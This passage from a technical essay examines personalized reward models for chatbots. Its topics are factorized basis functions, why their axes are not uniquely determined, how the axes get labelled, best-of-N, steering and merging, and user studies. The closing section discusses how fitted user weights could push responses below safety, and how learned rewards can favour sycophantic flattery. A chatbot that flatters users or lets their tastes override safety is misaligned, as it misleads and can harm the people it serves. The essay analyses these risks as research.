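Ben's weights of (−0.5, 1) become (0.25, −0.75). Response A, which scored (2, 0) on the old functions, scores (2, 2) on the new ones. Its predicted reward is still 2 for Ana and −1 for Ben, and every other prediction stays the same.

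The two versions describe Ana's and Ben's preferences differently. With the original functions, both like warmth but disagree about concision. With the new ones, both like responses that are concise and warm but disagree about the balance between the two. One could even use Ana's whole reward as one function and Ben's as the other, which gives them weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each function would then represent one person's overall taste rather than a single quality.

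This is an instance of the freedom, which also complicates training, to replace W with WR⁻¹ and Φ with RΦ for any invertible matrix R. Here R has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). With eight basis functions, R contains 64 numbers that one can vary almost freely. Eldagla and colleagues point out that this makes it meaningless to compare a single raw basis function with a concept, since a suitable R could give the comparison any result. (Strictly, the similarity can't exceed that between the concept and the closest mixture of the basis functions, but anything below that is possible.)

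Given enough comparisons, the choices determine how much more each user likes one response than another to the same prompt. This fixes the user's reward except for a constant that can differ between prompts. For example, adding 5 to Ana's score for every reply to a cooking prompt changes no prediction, so the model can't show whether she enjoys those replies more than replies to tax prompts. If the users' weights cover all K dimensions, the choices also determine the span of the basis functions, which is the set of all their weighted sums, up to such constants. The choices don't determine the individual functions within that span.

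The scale of the rewards depends on an assumption, because the Bradley–Terry model gives everyone's choices the same kind of randomness. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response both an average reward and a spread. Multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the paper needs extra judgments of single responses against two fixed thresholds to set the scale.

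With one basis function, the data leave only its size and sign undetermined, but the sign can matter a lot. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies a model in which several experts share one reward and each has a signed weight, which is negative if the expert's judgments are systematically backwards. Reversing the signs of the reward and all the weights fits the data equally well, so the choices can't show which experts those are. Which experts get negative weights depends on the starting values of the training run.

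### Assumptions that pick out particular axes

Interpreting the individual functions requires an added assumption that selects one set from the infinitely many. Held-out accuracy can't guide this choice, because it is the same for every set.

Principal component analysis, the most familiar option, finds perpendicular axes in users' rewards and orders them by how much users differ along each. It assumes that the real dimensions of taste are uncorrelated across people. Suppose that users' weights on concision and warmth vary equally and have a correlation of 0.2. The method then returns the sum and the difference of the two, with variances in the ratio 1.2 to 0.8. Any positive correlation, however weak, would produce the same axes. If the correlation is zero, the method has no basis for choosing one pair of perpendicular axes over another.

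Eldagla and colleagues follow principal component analysis with a varimax rotation when they need interpretable axes. Varimax comes from psychology, where researchers have long used it to turn students' exam results into factors such as linguistic and mathematical ability. It makes the entries as uneven as possible, with a few large ones and many near zero, by maximizing the sum of their fourth powers (when the columns have a fixed length). For example, if four users have weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the fourth powers add up to 4. After a rotation of 45 degrees, every entry is 0.71 or −0.71 and the sum is 2, so varimax keeps the original axes. If users were spread evenly around a circle, the sum would be the same for every rotation.

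Rohe and Zeng (2020) show in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that varimax rotation can recover the true axes if the factors are independent and have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Statisticians had long objected that rotated factors can't mean anything, because every rotation fits equally well when the factors are normally distributed. But the normal distribution is the only distribution of independent variables that looks the same after any rotation. Heavier tails here means a kurtosis above 3, where kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. Rohe and Zeng prove that a variable meets this condition whenever it is exactly zero more than five-sixths of the time, so the method suits qualities that a few people care about strongly and most people ignore.

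Plotting users' weights can show whether tastes in chatbot responses are like this. If the points form streaks radiating from the origin, rotating the streaks onto the axes is meaningful. Rohe and Zeng find such streaks in the words of 300,000 *New York Times* articles.

Noisy weights make the streaks harder to find. If the error variance of a user's fitted weight is as large as the true variance between users, and the error is roughly normal, the excess kurtosis falls to a quarter of its noise-free value. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sample size sufficient for recovering the rotation, and near the normal distribution this size grows as the inverse square of the excess kurtosis. The noise could therefore require 16 times as many users.

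Sparsity is also the idea behind sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a language model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a very large set. These features often look meaningful, but they are not unique in practice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. A model with eight basis functions has far less room for error, but the result suggests that a preference for sparse solutions may not be enough to determine a unique set of axes.

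LoRe's simplex constraint instead assumes that every user's reward is a weighted average of the basis functions, which are the corners of a simplex. But many simplexes can contain the same users. Suppose there are two basis functions, φ_1 and φ_2, and every user's weight on each is between 0.3 and 0.7. We can replace the functions with 0.7φ_1 + 0.3φ_2 and 0.3φ_1 + 0.7φ_2, and users at those limits then have weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1). *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) confirms that this kind of factorization needs further requirements to be unique.

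The basis functions would be easier to read as values if, for each one, at least one user cared about nothing else. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces this condition to the analysis of images taken at many wavelengths, where it requires each material to fill at least one pixel by itself. Even then, the fitting method has to prefer the smallest simplex that contains all the users, since a larger one would fit equally well. With that preference, a weaker condition is enough. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) describes it geometrically, as users being spread widely enough to touch every face of the simplex. LoRe's published objective contains no preference for a small simplex.

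If these conditions held, each basis function would be the complete reward function of an extreme user. That user would presumably want correct answers and good grammar in addition to their unusual preferences, so the basis function would represent something closer to a type of person than a single value.

### What a name can claim

Once the axes are chosen, calling one of them "formality" might mean only that its score rises when a response becomes more formal. The name might also mean that the axis is stable, so that another training run or dataset would produce it again. Or it might mean that the users value formality.

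A basis function can be easy to describe and can predict choices without representing a value, so each of these claims needs separate evidence. For example, LoRe's released code learned a basis function that detected square brackets. It was easy to describe and predicted choices extremely well, but it did not represent a value that people hold.

### Labels from the highest and lowest scores

Shenfeld and colleagues tried to name what PReF had learned from Attributes, the dataset in which GPT-4o plays users with assigned traits. They scored all the responses, took the principal components of the scores, and showed GPT-4 the responses at the two ends of each component. GPT-4 described the property that best separated the two groups, and a second prompt shortened the description to a phrase such as "Informal vs. Formal" or "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". Some of these labels matched the assigned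 traits.

This is better evidence than a plausible label for an unknown component, because the attributes are known. However, GPT-4o also wrote the responses, following instructions to be, for instance, formal and verbose. The responses therefore differ mostly in the planted traits, so many directions unrelated to users' choices would probably have produced similar labels.

The axes are also partly arbitrary. Multiplying one basis function by ten and dividing its weights by ten would leave the rewards unchanged but make that function dominate the first principal component of the scores. If GPT-4o gave every trait equal importance, users would vary equally on all seven attributes, so applying principal component analysis to their weights would not have separated the attributes either. Varimax might have done better because, for any given attribute, most users have no instructions, which gives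 a kurtosis of 3.5.

Labels based on extreme examples can also be convincing when the thing labelled has no special meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined the sentences that most strongly activated single units of a language model. One unit seemed to respond to song titles in one dataset, but its top sentences from Wikipedia had nothing to do with songs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that people found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for the model's own units, 82% of those for random directions, and only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. The patterns were real, but they didn't show that the units were special.

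PReF's labels need the same control, with random mixtures of the basis functions in place of the components. A stricter test would be to show each label to someone who hasn't seen the scores and ask them to predict which of two new responses scores higher. It would also help to rewrite responses so that only the named quality changes. If making a reply more formal raises the score, but making it longer or more cheerful doesn't, "formality" is a reasonable description.

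### Components that match attributes

Luo and colleagues also measured how accurate each of their first 100 principal components was by itself on each of their five test qualities, and reported the best one. These are the results with embeddings from the small Gemma-based reward model, with components numbered from 0:

| Quality | Single trained reward function | Best component | Which component |
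| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humor | 0.690 | 0.964 | 9 |
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 | 9, tied with 26 |
| Storytelling | 0.662 | 0.825 | 12 |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.817 | 0.885 | 12 |
| Scientific rigor | 0.881 | 0.881 | 34 |

Picking the best of 100 components inflates the accuracy, but not by enough to explain these figures. With about 85 comparisons per quality, the best of 100 components choosing at random would be right about 64% of the time. So component 9 does separate humorous responses from the alternatives.

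Component 9 doesn't necessarily measure humor. It is also the joint best at user-friendliness, so it could be picking up a casual tone that both qualities share. Component 12 has the same problem with storytelling and creativity. Even a weighted combination of 100 random directions, adapted to five comparisons, reached 0.907 on humor, so humor is easy to detect in these embeddings. Showing that a component is specific to humor would require testing its accuracy on all the other qualities, and ideally on humorous and serious responses with the same tone and length.

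Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not inspect the components individually and that the method doesn't control what each component means.

### Comparing a reward with known concepts

Eldagla and colleagues avoided the problem of arbitrary axes by studying the population part of their model, which does not change with R. They fitted it to 941 people from Community Alignment and calculated its cosine similarity to directions representing eleven concepts. To find each direction, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of responses that differed in that concept, then averaged the differences between the paired responses' embeddings.

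Seven of the eleven similarities were larger than chance would explain, but they were very small, between 0.03 and 0.08 in size. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so 0.08 is clearly more than noise but still far from a match. When the researchers randomly flipped which response counted as chosen and refitted the model, no concept stood out, which suggests that the similarities come from people's choices.

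The model probably learned fewer than seven separate things. The directions for safety and values had a similarity of 0.98, and by one measure all eleven concepts covered only about three and a half independent dimensions. The concept called "values" was among the four that did not stand out.

The researchers also had a second language model write text for six of the concepts from the same prompts:

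| Concept | Similarity to the population part | Similarity between the two models' versions of the concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 0.077 | 0.758 |
| Fluency | 0.062 | 0.775 |
| Diversity | 0.060 | 0.831 |
| Formatting | 0.053 | 0.930 |
| Repetition | −0.041 | −0.248 |
| Creativity | −0.022 (within chance) | 0.953 |

The repetition directions derived from the two models' texts are opposite, even though both sets of text look correct on inspection. With the first model's text, the population seems to dislike repetition, but using a different model's text could have reversed the sign. Directions from two halves of the same model's text had similarities of at least 0.85, so random variation between examples isn't the cause. Perhaps the two models repeat themselves in different ways, and each direction also includes whatever else changed along with the repetition. With the second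 model's text, diversity no longer stood out from chance.

Cosine similarity may also be the wrong way to compare reward directions. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated numbers, and across responses the first has a standard deviation of 10 and the second of 0.1. The reward directions (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) have a cosine similarity of −0.98, which makes them look like opposites. But their scores have a correlation of +0.98, because almost all the variation in the scores comes from the first number.

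In the real data, the population part has a cosine similarity of only 0.05 with the last layer of the original reward model, yet their scores on Community Alignment correlate at 0.75. A low cosine similarity with a concept therefore doesn't prove that the concept is unimportant. Scoring a varied set of responses for each concept and checking how strongly those scores correlate with the reward would be more informative.

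### Whether the same components come back

What people in this dataset want on average seems quite stable, even though the vector that represents it isn't. Eldagla and colleagues split the 941 people into two halves and fitted the population part to each. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores had a correlation of 0.92. The vector from one half also predicted the other half's choices almost as accurately as the other half's own vector did.

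Agreement across datasets was weaker. The directions fitted to PRISM and to Community Alignment had a similarity of 0.03, and their scores had a correlation of 0.61. On Community Alignment, the PRISM direction predicted 59.8% of choices, while the original reward model predicted 63.6%. Some of what the model learns from one group of people and prompts evidently doesn't carry over to another.

These results concern the average taste and don't show whether the separate dimensions of disagreement are stable. In the fits on Community Alignment, the per-user directions were almost the same as the population direction, so there was no reproducible personal component to name.

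Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, find that sparse autoencoder features that fail to reappear in another run can still span a space that does. This suggests comparing the spaces learned in different runs of a personal reward model before comparing their individual axes. Two runs might produce the same two-dimensional space of differences between people, with concision and warmth as the axes in one run and their sum and difference as the axes in the other. If only the space is stable, the names of the individual axes are a matter of convenience.

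### Style, length and formatting

Even a stable component with clear content may measure something less interesting than its name suggests. A component labeled "thoroughness" may give higher scores to long answers, and one labeled "clarity" may give higher scores to answers with headings.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find features that describe people's choices in words. An earlier version of this work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. Its example of such a concept is a response with several paragraphs and headers. If formatting explains many choices, a model can predict well without learning much about anybody's values.

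Eldagla and colleagues checked whether length explained their results. Across 66,540 held-out pairs, word count predicted the chosen response only 50.8% of the time, and character count did no better than chance. So length alone can't explain the population part's accuracy. But this check would miss a split in which half of the people want longer answers and half want shorter ones, because the two groups would cancel out. Formatting was also one of the seven concepts that stood out.

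The best way to separate such readings is to vary the underlying qualities independently. Suppose someone chooses a secular message of condolence in plain prose over a religious one with headings and bullet points. The choice might reflect a preference about religion or about formatting. A researcher could write all four combinations, then ask for comparisons between messages with the same formatting to isolate the effect of content, and between messages with the same content to isolate the effect of formatting. Statistical adjustment for length and formatting is easier, but it works poorly when the qualities nearly always occur together.

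A user may sincerely prefer short answers, and a personal reward model should learn that stylistic preference. But it is a mistake to report it as a commitment to modesty or efficiency.

### From a preference to a value

Saying that a person values something is a claim about the reasons for their choices, but comparisons record only the choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would assume the student liked Brown's small classes. A model that treats all differences between the schools equally would assign the same probability to the student liking names that come early in the alphabet.

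The dataset also limits which values can show up. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If all the responses in a dataset are equally honest, nobody's choices can reveal how much they value honesty. An expressed preference can also have several explanations. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbots, tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. Some of those users may like toxic content, but others may just have wanted an answer.

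Wojtowicz and colleagues name the dimensions before fitting any user's weights. A language model lists reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses them into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as tradition or privacy for moral dilemmas. It judges which options score higher on each dimension, and a regression finds the matching directions in the embeddings. Because each function is tied to a named dimension, the functions can't be rotated freely.

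They tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films, each making 20 choices. Weights on the named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than weights on the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The named dimensions also did at least as well as principal components, so using them did not reduce accuracy. This is encouraging, but people did not judge chatbot responses in either experiment. The 15 named dimensions for such responses captured only 6% of the variation between embeddings, whereas 10 dimensions captured 15% in each of the other two domains.

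Named features may also make personal tastes easier to find. Movva and colleagues report that fitting separate weights for each annotator on subjective features improved predictions on Community Alignment, the dataset where Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal deviations.

The same experiments show a problem with confirming a value by asking people whether a description fits them. In one condition, participants saw what the model had inferred from each of their film choices and could remove any inference they disagreed with. They clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to one based on choices alone, by about one point on a six-point scale. But their corrections did not improve predictions of their choices (the estimated change was −0.7 points). The researchers retuned the model before measuring accuracy, so the summaries came from slightly different settings.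 Still, people may like a summary because it repeats what they have just told the system. In the other three conditions, corrections improved accuracy by 2.3 to 4.5 points, so people's accounts of themselves do contain useful information.

Evidence that a person holds a value would be stronger if it came from several sources that could conflict. The person should still choose in line with the value when the responses are equal in length and style, when doing so means giving up something else they like, when the topic is unfamiliar, and when they are asked again some weeks later. They should also recognize the value as a reason for their choices before seeing the model's suggestion.

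PRISM would allow a modest first test, because its participants rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. One could check whether weights fitted to a participant's choices predict that participant's ratings better than another participant's weights do. But the ratings are coarse. The sample profile that Shenfeld and colleagues print gives six of the eight qualities the maximum of 100, so one can infer very little from it about what that person would choose when two of those six conflict.

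## Producing responses that fit a user's weights

Fitted weights predict which of two existing responses a person would prefer, but a chatbot also has to produce new responses. Reinforcement learning against each user's reward would require a separately trained copy of the language model for every user. A weighted sum avoids this, because its average splits into parts. For responses from a given language model,

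E[r_u] = Σ_k w_uk E[φ_k].

Developers can therefore do the heavy computation once for each of the K basis functions, before they know anything about the user, and combine the results when they have the user's weights. Barreto and colleagues say this is perhaps the main reason to choose a linear model.

### Picking the best of N responses

The language model writes N responses to the prompt, the reward model scores each one on the K basis functions, and the system returns the response with the highest sum under the user's weights. Suppose three candidates score (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) on concision and warmth. Ana's weights of (1, 0.5) give rewards of 2, 1.5 and 1, so she gets the first response. Ben's weights of (−0.5, 1) give −1, 0.5 and 2, so he gets the third.

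This works even with a language model that the developer can only reach over the internet, but it requires N times as much generation, plus scoring. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) found that scoring candidates with an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about as long as generating them. Their scorer is a small network that uses embeddings the language model has already computed, which makes scoring about ten thousand times faster. Basis functions can use the same embeddings.

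The benefit grows slowly with N, the number of candidates. If the candidates' rewards are roughly normally distributed, the best of 8 is on average 1.4 standard deviations above a typical response, and the best of 40 is 2.2 above. The user gets only a fraction ρ of this gain, where ρ is the correlation between the fitted reward and the person's true reward. If ρ is 0.50 for a shared reward model and 0.55 for a personal one, the gains with 8 candidates are 0.71 and 0.78 standard deviations. Using the shared model with 11 candidates would close this gap.

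### Steering the next word

A system can also influence the response while the language model is writing it. A reward model trained on finished responses may score unfinished ones inaccurately, so this method needs a value function V_k for each basis function. V_k takes an unfinished response and predicts the finished response's score, φ_k. Training data are easy to make by having the language model finish many responses and then scoring them. V_k learns to predict each final score from earlier points in the text.

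At each step, the system takes the likeliest next words, estimates the K values that would follow from each, and changes the word's probability p to one proportional to

p · exp( s Σ_k w_uk V_k ),

where s sets the strength of the steering. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.6 and values of (1, 0) for concision and warmth, and another has a probability of 0.4 and values of (0, 1). With s = 1, the first word's probability rises to 0.71 for Ana and falls to 0.25 for Ben. Unlike in best-of-N, the size of the weights matters here, since doubling them has the same effect as doubling s.

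The system writes only one response, but it has to train the value functions first and then run them on several possible words at every step. It also needs access to the language model's word probabilities.

The weighted sum of the value functions is only an approximation, because each V_k assumes that the language model will finish the response without further steering. Suppose one candidate for the next word leads to a response that scores either (2, 0) or (0, 2) with equal probability, and a second candidate always leads to one that scores (1.2, 1). The values are (1, 1) and (1.2, 1), so Ana's weighted sums are 1.5 and 1.7, and the steering favors the second word. But with further steering, the first word could lead to (2, 0), which is worth 2 to Ana.

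Shenfeld and colleagues used a method of this kind, value augmented sampling, for their simulated PRISM participants. Ma and colleagues tried a version that takes less computation. It uses their scorer for finished responses and intervenes only when the language model's prediction of the next word is uncertain. On two of their three kinds of task, it did about as well as choosing the best of two to four candidates, with only the computation needed to generate one. It did slightly worse on the third.

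### Merging trained models

The third route is to train one copy of the language model to maximize each reward function, then average the copies' parameters:

θ_u = Σ_k w_uk θ_k.

Shen and colleagues do this in Bayesian Pairwise Merging, using the average weights from their posterior. They trained 16 to 29 copies per task, each as a small set of LoRA matrices on top of a common model. After that, a new user requires only one merge, and generation takes the same compute as with an ordinary model, though the provider has to load different matrices for each user.

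Averaging parameters may not maximize the average reward. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and the two rewards are −θ² and −4(θ − 1)². Training a copy on each reward gives θ = 0 and θ = 1. A user with equal weights gets a merged model with θ = 0.5 and a reward of −0.625, but θ = 0.8 would give a reward of −0.4. The best θ is closer to 1 because the second reward drops off more steeply. Shen and colleagues state the extra assumption needed for correct weights to produce the best merged model, and their method can be useful even when this assumption fails.

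Merging also suits some reward functions better than others. Shen and colleagues trained their copies on standard evaluation metrics, each of which is a sensible goal by itself. A learned basis function may not be. For example, a model trained only for concision might write almost nothing. Negative weights are also awkward because they require moving away from a trained copy instead of averaging.

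| Route | Work in advance | Work for each user | Work for each response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of N | None beyond the basis functions | None beyond fitting the weights | N generations and N scorings |
| Steering | Train K value functions | None beyond fitting the weights | One generation, with value estimates for several words at each step |
| Merging | Train K copies of the model | One merge | One generation |

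### The study with 28 volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 comparisons determined the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one response came directly from GPT-4o and the other was a personalized version. The volunteers did not know that the task had two parts.

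The researchers couldn't retrain GPT-4o, so they used best-of-N. They had GPT-4o revise its original answer in many styles, each defined by a random pair of traits such as formal and humorous, then picked the revision with the highest reward under the volunteer's weights. The basis functions came from Attributes, the dataset of simulated users.

The volunteers preferred the personalized response 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. This is a good result for 15 comparisons and basis functions learned without any human choices. The interval is about twice as wide as it would be for 420 independent choices, so the volunteers probably differed a lot in how often they preferred the personalized response. This fits a chart of 25 participants, in which some chose it almost every time and others were close to indifferent.

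However, the study doesn't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of revision. Every personalized response was a second draft, while GPT-4o's original answer was a first draft, and people may prefer second drafts whatever their tastes. The volunteers may also have shared tastes, perhaps for a more engaging tone, in which case one set of weights for everybody could have worked as well. Differences between volunteers don't rule this out, because some people may like livelier answers more than others do. A better comparison would have been with a revision chosen using the average weights or another volunteer's weights.

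### Tests without human judges

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with a shared reward model on simulated users. PReF's responses won about 10% more often on PRISM and over 25% more often on Attributes. On PRISM, responses steered by PReF beat the language model's ordinary ones 76.7% of the time after five answers from the user and 80.2% after ten. When the language model was instead given instructions the participant had written for it, its responses won 61.9% of the time. But a language model judged the responses, and PReF had been trained on choices that GPT-4o made while playing the same participants. The test therefore favors PReF over written instructions, which had no such training.

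Barreto and colleagues compared responses using a formula for each simulated user, based on features such as length and the share of adverbs, instead of a language-model judge. Two Gemma 2 models each wrote 20 responses to every UltraFeedback prompt. RFM, with 32 basis functions and 30 comparisons from each user, and a shared reward model each picked one response from up to 40 candidates. RFM's pick won more often than the shared model's, and its share of wins grew with the number of candidates. This shows that the selection works on text from models other than those that wrote the training responses. The experiment gives little evidence of how much real people would gain, because the formula was designed to give the users opposite tastes.

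*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports a best-of-8 test of its method, VRF, on unseen PRISM users. GPT-5 mini wrote each candidate in a different style. GPT-5.1 then read the user's profile and compared each method's pick with a shared reward model's pick. VRF did better than the other personal methods, even for users with only three to five comparisons. But the paper gives win rates relative to the lowest one, so they rank the methods but don't show how often VRF beat the shared model.

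A judge that reads a profile is also a poor substitute for the person. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants to talk with four language models and rank them. GPT-4o read each participant's profile and conversations and identified their favorite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. The model that participants rated highest was also the one they ranked first 69% of the time. GPT-4o's overall ranking of the four models was nearly right, but it reversed the top two, one of which was personalized and the other trained on everybody's choices together. GPT-5.1 may be a better judge, but tests of personal weights need a judge that gets this kind of comparison right.

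### Using somebody else's weights to choose

Ma and colleagues ran the weight-swapping test on generated responses. They prompted a language model with a summary of an Amazon, Yelp or Google user's profile, and it wrote 64 explanations of why a product or business would suit that user. Several methods, including PReF, LoRe, PAL and VPL, then each picked one explanation. The researchers compared each pick with the user's own explanation, which was based on their review. They scored the match by ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order.

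The picks of these methods scored between about 0.15 and 0.27. Giving each user another user's fitted parameters changed the score by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, so any changes in the picks made almost no difference to measured quality. This doesn't show how many picks changed, since two different explanations can be equally close to the reference.

Ma and colleagues' explanation is that all 64 candidates were already written for the user, because the prompt included the user's profile, so the remaining task was to recognize a good one. I find this plausible, but the weights may also have been poor. The researchers fitted them to comparisons from at most eight earlier interactions per user, and they picked the winner of each comparison by ROUGE-L score, not by the user's own choice. Overlap with a person's review of one restaurant may be a poor guide to what that person would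 write about another.

When the prompt did not describe the user, Shen and colleagues found that every persona in six simulated pairs preferred the model merged for it to the one merged for its partner. A proof-of-concept test with people showed the same pattern. So personal weights may matter most when the language model has no other information about the person. That would limit their use in commercial chatbots, which usually put such information in the prompt already.

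### What the weights should not control

Some qualities should not depend on a user's taste. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding a safety score to the learned functions. This could help, but they did not test it, and its effect would depend heavily on who sets its weight.

If the system fits the safety weight like any other, the weight can be negative. Someone who dislikes refusals might repeatedly choose the response with the lower safety score to get an answer. With a weight of −0.5 on safety, best-of-N would select the less safe of two otherwise equal responses, and a larger N would provide more extreme responses to select from. The simplex constraint would prevent negative weights but still allow a safety weight of zero.

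The obvious remedy is to give safety the same positive weight c for everyone and fit only the rest:

r_u = c · safety + Σ_k w_uk φ_k.

A fixed safety weight c still lets other qualities outweigh safety. Suppose c is 2, an unsafe response scores 0 on safety, and a safe one scores 1. If the user's own weights favor the unsafe response by 1.5, the safe one scores 0.5 higher overall. Another user might have the same tastes but choose more consistently, which makes all the fitted weights twice as large. The unsafe response's advantage is then 3, and it scores 1 higher overall. A fixed weight therefore protects consistent users less, unless the system first rescales everyone's weights to the same size.

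With best-of-N, it is safer for the system to discard every candidate below a certain safety score, then use the user's weights to choose among the rest. This also helps if a learned basis function happens to favor unsafe responses, a problem that a fixed weight on safety would not prevent. Steering and merging don't allow this filtering, so the system would have to check the response after it is finished.

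Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery, is a harder case because people reward it. The evidence comes from PRISM-X, which tested a different kind of personalization. Its personalized model also has user weights, but they mix shared vectors that are placed before the prompt and act like ten artificial words. It uses no basis reward functions, and training changes the language model directly.

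Kirk and colleagues compared this model with one trained on all participants' pooled choices, an ordinary Llama model, and models with a description of the user in the prompt. Participants preferred both trained models to the others, but on a 100-point scale they rated the personalized model only 1.5 points above the pooled one. GPT-5.4 graded the conversations for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10, and the two trained models together scored 0.50 higher than the rest. Because that figure combines the personalized and pooled models, it doesn't show that personalization makes a model more sycophantic.

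It does show a risk for any reward learned from people's choices. Among conversations of equal length that were alike on three other traits, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher. A basis function could easily capture this pattern, and the people who respond most to flattery would then get the most flattery. Developers could filter out sycophantic candidates in the same way as unsafe ones, but they would be overriding a preference that users express. Choices made just after reading a response can't show whether the person would still want that kind of response after months of using the chatbot.
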